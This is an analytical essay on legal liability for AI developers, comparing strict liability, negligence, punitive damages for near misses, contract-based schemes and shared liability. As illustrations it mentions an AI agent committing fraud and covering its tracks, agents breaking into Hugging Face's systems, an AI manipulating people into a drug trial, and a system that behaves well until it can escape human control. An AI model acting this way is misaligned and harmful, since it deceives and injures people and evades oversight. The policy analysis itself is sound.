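Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the EU already had a full set of rules in its AI Act, parts of which were not yet in force. The AI Act lets regulators fine AI companies, but the fines do not compensate victims. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has raised the idea of a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The European Parliament cannot introduce legislation, so the Commission, which withdrew the last directive, would have to propose a new one.

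## Would stronger liability make AI developers safer?

Companies that held data took somewhat more care when the law made breaches more expensive, though less than simple models predict and often only where the law rewarded it. AI developers might respond more strongly or more weakly, because the harm they can cause differs from a data breach in several ways.

### How AI harm differs from a data breach

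AI developers should respond to liability more than the typical breached company did. Thousands of organisations used MOVEit, whereas the most advanced AI models come from a handful of companies with large legal departments. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in a Yale law journal, that sophisticated companies are the most likely to respond rationally to liability. OpenAI already faces about a dozen lawsuits. Few breaches of any kind lead to one, and a small retailer may not think about being sued until after a breach. The small number of AI developers also makes regulation easier, since officials can watch five developers more closely than thousands of retailers.

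The case for liability also depends on who is harmed. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Liability* that users harmed by an AI system can put pressure on the developer by switching to a competitor, which strangers can't do. Equifax's victims were mostly strangers, and so are people whose systems an AI agent breaks into, so the argument for liability drawn from data breaches applies fully to those cases. It is weaker for chatbots that harm their own users, because developers with a bad reputation can lose customers. But the worst chatbot cases involve deaths, and a bereaved family has far more reason to sue than someone who spent an afternoon dealing with a data breach.

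The case for making a developer pay is stronger when its model misbehaves than when a criminal breaks in, because the developer may be the only one who could have prevented the misbehaviour. The developer's response is harder to predict, though, because nobody knows how to make an advanced model reliably safe, whereas companies have known for years how to store passwords securely. Liability gives a developer a reason to look for a method, but the developer may not find one.

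Tracing a loss to its source is again a problem when a criminal misuses a model. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) illustrates this with the example of a stolen bank login.

The largest possible losses are also much greater. Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) compares an AI catastrophe to the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A precaution that cut the chance of such a loss by a tenth of a percentage point would prevent $16 billion of expected harm. But a developer with $500 billion in assets would save only $500 million, about 3% of that, because it can't lose more than its assets. Liability is therefore weaker for disasters on this scale than it was for data breaches, though it is stronger for ordinary harm, because the biggest AI developers can pay judgments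 that would bankrupt most breached companies.

### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. US courts call such activities *abnormally dangerous* and apply strict liability to them.

Weil objects to negligence mainly because courts ask narrow questions. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court will ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a heavy car. Weil expects courts to similarly ask whether an AI developer ran the usual safety tests, but not whether it should have released the model at all.

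This gap is serious if the usual tests are inadequate. Under strict liability, the developer might delay the model's release until safeguards improve. Weil adds that strict liability works even when experts disagree about the danger. A regulator has to judge the risk in advance, but a strictly liable developer that believes its model is safe can release it and pay for the harm if it is wrong.

Weil helped design the Rhode Island bill that would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to outsiders. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends fraudulent emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks. Under current law, the victims would have to identify a precaution the developer had neglected. Under the bill, they would instead have to show that the agent's conduct would be a *tort* (a civil wrong) if a human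 had done it, and that neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended or could have foreseen it.

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) applies the argument to the break-in at Hugging Face. Developers themselves say their safeguards are imperfect, so some risk remains however careful they are, as with dynamite. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved this kind of strict liability for physical injury and property damage. Courts are also reluctant to add to the list of activities it covers, and they usually don't apply it to the maker of a dangerous object once the maker has sold it, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain. A legislature would probably have to extend it to AI developers.

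The strongest objection concerns misuse. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner uses the lessons to break into someone's cryptocurrency wallet. A general strict liability rule would make the developer pay, although it had done little more than provide a model that teaches well. The Rhode Island bill largely avoids this objection because it applies only if the user was innocent, which would leave misuse to other law.

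### Punitive damages for near misses

Strict liability has little effect on risks of harm so large that the developer could never pay for it. Weil proposes *punitive damages*, which a court awards on top of compensation, when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. His example is an AI system running a drug trial that manipulates people into taking part, some of whom suffer terrible side effects. The victims could collect compensation for their injuries, and the court would add an amount for the larger risk the developer took by using a system that would deceive people.

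Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but a developer that can pay at most $20 billion would expect to pay only $2 million a year. Suppose also that the same failure causes 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, or about one every ten years. If a court awarded $10 billion in punitive damages for each near miss, the developer would expect to pay $1 billion a year, the same as the expected harm.

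The award for each near miss should equal the harm from the catastrophe divided by the number of near misses expected per catastrophe. The fewer near misses are expected, the larger each award has to be, and at some point the developer cannot pay it.

| Near misses per catastrophe | Award needed for a $10tn catastrophe | Largest catastrophe that a developer able to pay $20bn would fully count |
|---|---|---|
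| 1,000 | $10bn | $20tn |
| 100 | $100bn | $2tn |
| 10 | $1tn | $200bn |

Weil accepts that the method fails if near misses are rare. The hacking incidents of 2026 suggest that some dangerous behaviour first appears in cases that do limited damage, but they don't show how many such cases to expect before a disaster. One of the failures Weil fears most is a system that behaves well until it has a chance to escape human control. Such a system might produce no near misses, so punitive damages would do least to prevent this kind of failure.

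A court would also have to estimate the probability and cost of something that had never happened. Lowering the estimated probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million would cut the award by 99%. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A $10 billion award for $5 million of actual harm would be 2,000 times the compensation.

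### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main rule but change parts of it. In misuse cases, negligence has the advantage of letting courts weigh a model's danger against its usefulness. He doubts that courts could limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities, as some writers propose. An ability to attack power grids unaided might qualify, but an ability to find flaws in complicated code is a harder case because defenders need it as much as attackers do. He argues that to decide such cases, courts would have to make the same judgements about risk and benefit as they do under negligence.

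Proving carelessness is harder when only the developer understands the technology. Outside experts are scarce, and many used to work for AI companies or depend on them for access to models. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine". If a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort for a human, such as encouraging a suicide, a jury could find the developer careless on that evidence alone. The developer could still try to persuade the jury that it took reasonable care. He would also extend the developer's duty of care to some purely financial losses, such as when a malfunctioning sales agent defrauds a customer. In these cases, the victim would be in nearly the same position as under strict liability.

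Ramakrishnan also relies on Shavell's finding that the judgment-proof problem is milder under negligence. In one of his examples, a developer has $5 billion in assets and a model with a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table show the cost of each programme plus the expected loss.

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Total cost to society | Developer's cost under strict liability |
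|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4bn | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2.01bn | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1.05bn | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $400m | $205m |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but a strictly liable developer would choose the basic one because the developer can lose no more than $5 billion. If courts treated the advanced programme as reasonable care, a negligence rule would do better than strict liability. The developer could avoid liability by spending $50 million on the advanced programme, which is less than the $60 million it would expect to pay with the basic one.

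But if courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would still choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy, since $60 million is much less than $200 million. On Ramakrishnan's figures, then, negligence creates a large enough incentive to adopt the advanced programme but not the comprehensive one, although he writes that it would provide a significant incentive to adopt both.

Ramakrishnan and Weil also disagree about whether negligence liability can affect how much risky activity developers undertake. In an unpublished 2026 paper that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that some failures come from behaviour that "current science cannot predict or prevent", so no court could name a precaution that the developer had neglected. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model that could fail in this way can itself be careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest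 court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use.

That precedent is less helpful for AI, because the hard cases involve models that are very useful to most people but carry a small risk of disaster. Ramakrishnan's other evidence is more persuasive. He found no AI developer that had responded to a lawsuit by arguing that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers that were sued argued that they had taken reasonable precautions, presumably because a jury would disapprove of a company releasing something it could not control.

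### When there is no settled standard of care

Both versions of negligence require a jury to decide what a careful developer would have done. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) notes that people have tried for decades to define reasonable software development, with little agreement and little evidence that one approach is safer than another. AI could have the same problem. A framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology lists goals such as safety and fairness but leaves the choice of measurements and limits to "human judgment".

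Choi suggests treating AI developers somewhat like doctors. Doctors usually meet their duty of care if they follow an accepted practice, even when other doctors strongly disagree with it. This *customary care* standard would leave room for different approaches while the field is changing. Developers would have to testify about what the custom was, and a court could still punish obviously unacceptable practices. Choi recommends compiling lists of the worst AI development practices, as some organisations have done for cybersecurity.

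Judging care by industry custom is risky because a whole industry may have bad habits. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about tugboats that had no working radio receivers. Few tugboats had them at the time, but the court still found the owner careless, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Under a customary standard, the owner would probably have won, and so would an AI developer that tested a model for a week because its rivals did the same. A customary standard therefore seems safest for questions on which experts honestly disagree, such as which of two testing methods works better, and worst for deciding how much time and money to spend on safety.

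Choi also argues that strict liability can force a developer to use what it knows about preventing harm, but is only a penalty if the developer doesn't know how to prevent harm at a reasonable cost. Weil would answer that the penalty still gives the developer a reason to do more research or delay the release. Choi accepts that people who think AI is not ready for the public should prefer strict liability.

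### Contracts, and people who have none

In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Dean Ball proposes assigning liability mainly through contracts. AI systems acting for the developer and the customer would negotiate who pays for what, based on the risks of each use. A developer might promise a florist generous compensation and offer a hospital much less. Developers that took part would be protected from tort claims. Ball argues that software has driven American growth for two decades partly because it faced so little liability, and fears that lawsuits could end this.

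Contracts suit business customers that have some bargaining power and can compare offers and insure themselves. They do much less for everyone else, including third parties who never signed one. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to any terms for the agents that broke into its systems. A reader of Ball's essay objected that the main dispute is about such third parties. When they are harmed, someone has to bear the loss, and a careless developer could have prevented it more easily than the victim.

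Ball responds that contracts can include compensation for third parties and that lawmakers can set minimum terms. But if neither the developer nor its customer is liable to third parties, neither has a reason to offer them more than the minimum. Their compensation would then depend on the law, as it does now.

Ball also considers two compromises. Developers could accept a central regulator in exchange for limits on their liability, or they could receive a safe harbour for following industry best practices. He concedes that his contract system probably wouldn't cover catastrophes, but he thinks liability alone would do little about them either, since managers tend to ignore such extreme risks.

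### Sharing liability for catastrophes

Friedman proposes that when an AI company causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other leading AI companies should pay the rest. The proposal is based on American insurance guaranty associations, in which surviving insurers cover the customers of one that fails. A formula would set each company's share according to how risky it is, using measures such as computing power and revenue from AI.

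Suppose a developer causes $1 trillion of damage and can pay only $200 billion. Under shared liability, the other companies would owe the remaining $800 billion, and a company with a quarter share would owe $200 billion of that. Each company would have a reason to watch its rivals, press them to be careful and share its own safety research. Friedman also expects companies to form mutual insurers, which would charge less to members with good safety practices.

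Friedman would make a company's rivals pay only after the company has spent everything it has, so it loses as much as it would have without the scheme. This is his main answer to the objection that a company will take more risks if its rivals have to pay for them. He also points out that under current law, victims already bear the losses the company can't cover, and they can do much less to supervise an AI developer than its competitors can.

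It is less certain whether rivals could supervise one another. They would need access to secret research, and they would benefit from keeping new competitors out. The formula could also reward the wrong thing, since computing power and revenue measure a company's size better than its carefulness. Even together, the companies might be unable to pay for a $16 trillion loss. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) questions whether taxpayers should back AI companies as they have backed nuclear plants. Friedman also recognises that his scheme depends on courts finding the first company liable. If courts rarely do, its rivals face little risk of having to pay.

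### The cost of insuring wide liability

Mark Geistfeld objects that victims may end up paying too much for strict liability. In his abstract, which Robinette posted on a law blog, he explains that many injured people already have insurance, such as health cover. If an AI developer becomes liable for the same injuries, it also buys insurance and passes the cost on through higher prices, so people pay twice to insure against one injury.

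Suppose strict liability prevented $50 million of injuries a year but added $80 million to the cost of insurance. The people it was meant to protect would be safer but $30 million worse off. This objection to strict liability is strongest for physical injuries, because so many people have health insurance. It is weaker when an AI agent steals the identity of a stranger who has no insurance for the loss. It also matters less for catastrophes, which neither kind of insurance would fully cover.

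### Doubts about any kind of liability

The race between developers could weaken all of these rules. If the first company to develop a much more capable model expects to win most of the market, it may accept a large risk of a lawsuit. Liability at least applies to its rivals too, so a careful company doesn't bear the cost of safety alone. But if only one country has strict rules, developers may move elsewhere, and Weil warns that victims may struggle to collect from a foreign company with few local assets. Ramakrishnan also warns that a developer facing a ruinous judgment may take even greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

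Developers also earn only part of the value their models create. Suppose a medical feature is worth $100 million a year to its users, causes $30 million of harm and earns the developer $10 million. It is worth keeping, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would remove it. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability could similarly lead developers to make chatbots refuse to answer useful questions about medicines, and notes that lawsuits have probably driven some vaccines off the market. Weil would use subsidies to reward the benefits. As Ramakrishnan replies, a general subsidy would not solve the problem, because the developer could keep the money and still remove the feature.

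Similarly, even a fully liable developer may spend too little on safety research, because a discovery that makes models safer also helps every competitor that copies it. Weil accepts this and suggests prizes and public funding.

Liability may also change developers' documentation more than their conduct. Under a negligence standard, lawyers can tell managers that following best practice will protect the company in court. This may lead to better testing, or only to better records. Kierans and colleagues argue that good documentation can both improve safety and reduce liability, but they also cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance procedures allowed serious problems to persist.

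A developer might also avoid looking for risks, because test results that reveal a danger can help a claimant prove that the company knew about it and may lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying for AI because the companies that create the risks also have most of the expertise needed to understand them. He suggests that legislatures could increase the damages for developers that don't investigate and disclose harm or don't hire independent evaluators. Developers would pay these higher damages only after someone had been hurt and won a case.

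### Small developers and open-weight models

Small developers have fewer lawyers and fewer assets than large ones, and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that different liability rules in each state would put them at a disadvantage. Weil replies that strict liability gives companies no list of state requirements to follow, because they have the same incentive everywhere to make their systems safe enough to justify the risk. This would reduce paperwork, but it wouldn't help a careful start-up that couldn't afford insurance or survive one large judgment, and a reckless start-up with few assets would lose little from such a judgment.

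Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. They can't withdraw an open-weight model after release, and users can remove its safeguards. But open release also has benefits that the developer isn't paid for, such as letting outside researchers study the model and giving customers an alternative to the largest companies. Full strict liability could therefore end some releases that do more good than harm.

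In other cases, liability might encourage developers to release models openly because attacks that use them can be harder to trace. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep usage records, which may help a victim show which model an attacker used. If the attacker downloaded an open-weight model, there may be no such records. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law partly corrects this incentive, because a court can find the developer careless for choosing the riskier form of release. But the victim would first have to connect the attack to that model.

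Neither rule covers the indirect effects of publishing a model. Weil gives the example of a release that helps competitors catch up and leads another developer to rush out a dangerous product. The people harmed by that product could hardly sue the company that published the first model.

### Slow courts and the case for standards

Tort cases can take years or even decades, and most settle before a court decides what the defendant should have done. More than two and a half years after the MOVEit attack, the judge in the litigation was still deciding which claims could continue. A developer might have replaced an AI model several times by the time a court ruled on its safety tests. The threat of a lawsuit can change a company's behaviour much sooner, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, but it gives a developer only a vague idea of what to change.

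These delays are one reason to combine liability with standards set in advance. A regulator can require a developer to test a model, report incidents and let outsiders check its work before anyone is hurt. These duties apply even when the possible harm is more than the company could pay for, and they would produce information that liability can discourage developers from gathering. Schwarcz and Wolff reached a similar conclusion from the history of cyber insurance. Ramakrishnan argued in a 2024 newspaper article that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature. He now considers regulation urgent because models with highly dangerous abilities are beginning to appear.

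Safety standards should be combined with liability. Weil is right that nobody can yet write rules that would make advanced AI safe, and a developer that only has to follow the rules has no financial reason to look for dangers they omit. Liability for harm that occurs despite compliance gives it one. Lam's model of software security supports a similar combination of standards and liability.

Regulation and liability can also reinforce each other in court. Under US law, breaking a safety rule is strong evidence of negligence, so if there were a clear standard, victims could avoid much of the argument over what careful developers do. Complying with the rule usually doesn't protect a company completely, since a court can still find that it should have done more. A safe harbour like Ball's would give compliant developers that protection, leaving them no legal reason to exceed a standard that is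 likely to be out of date.
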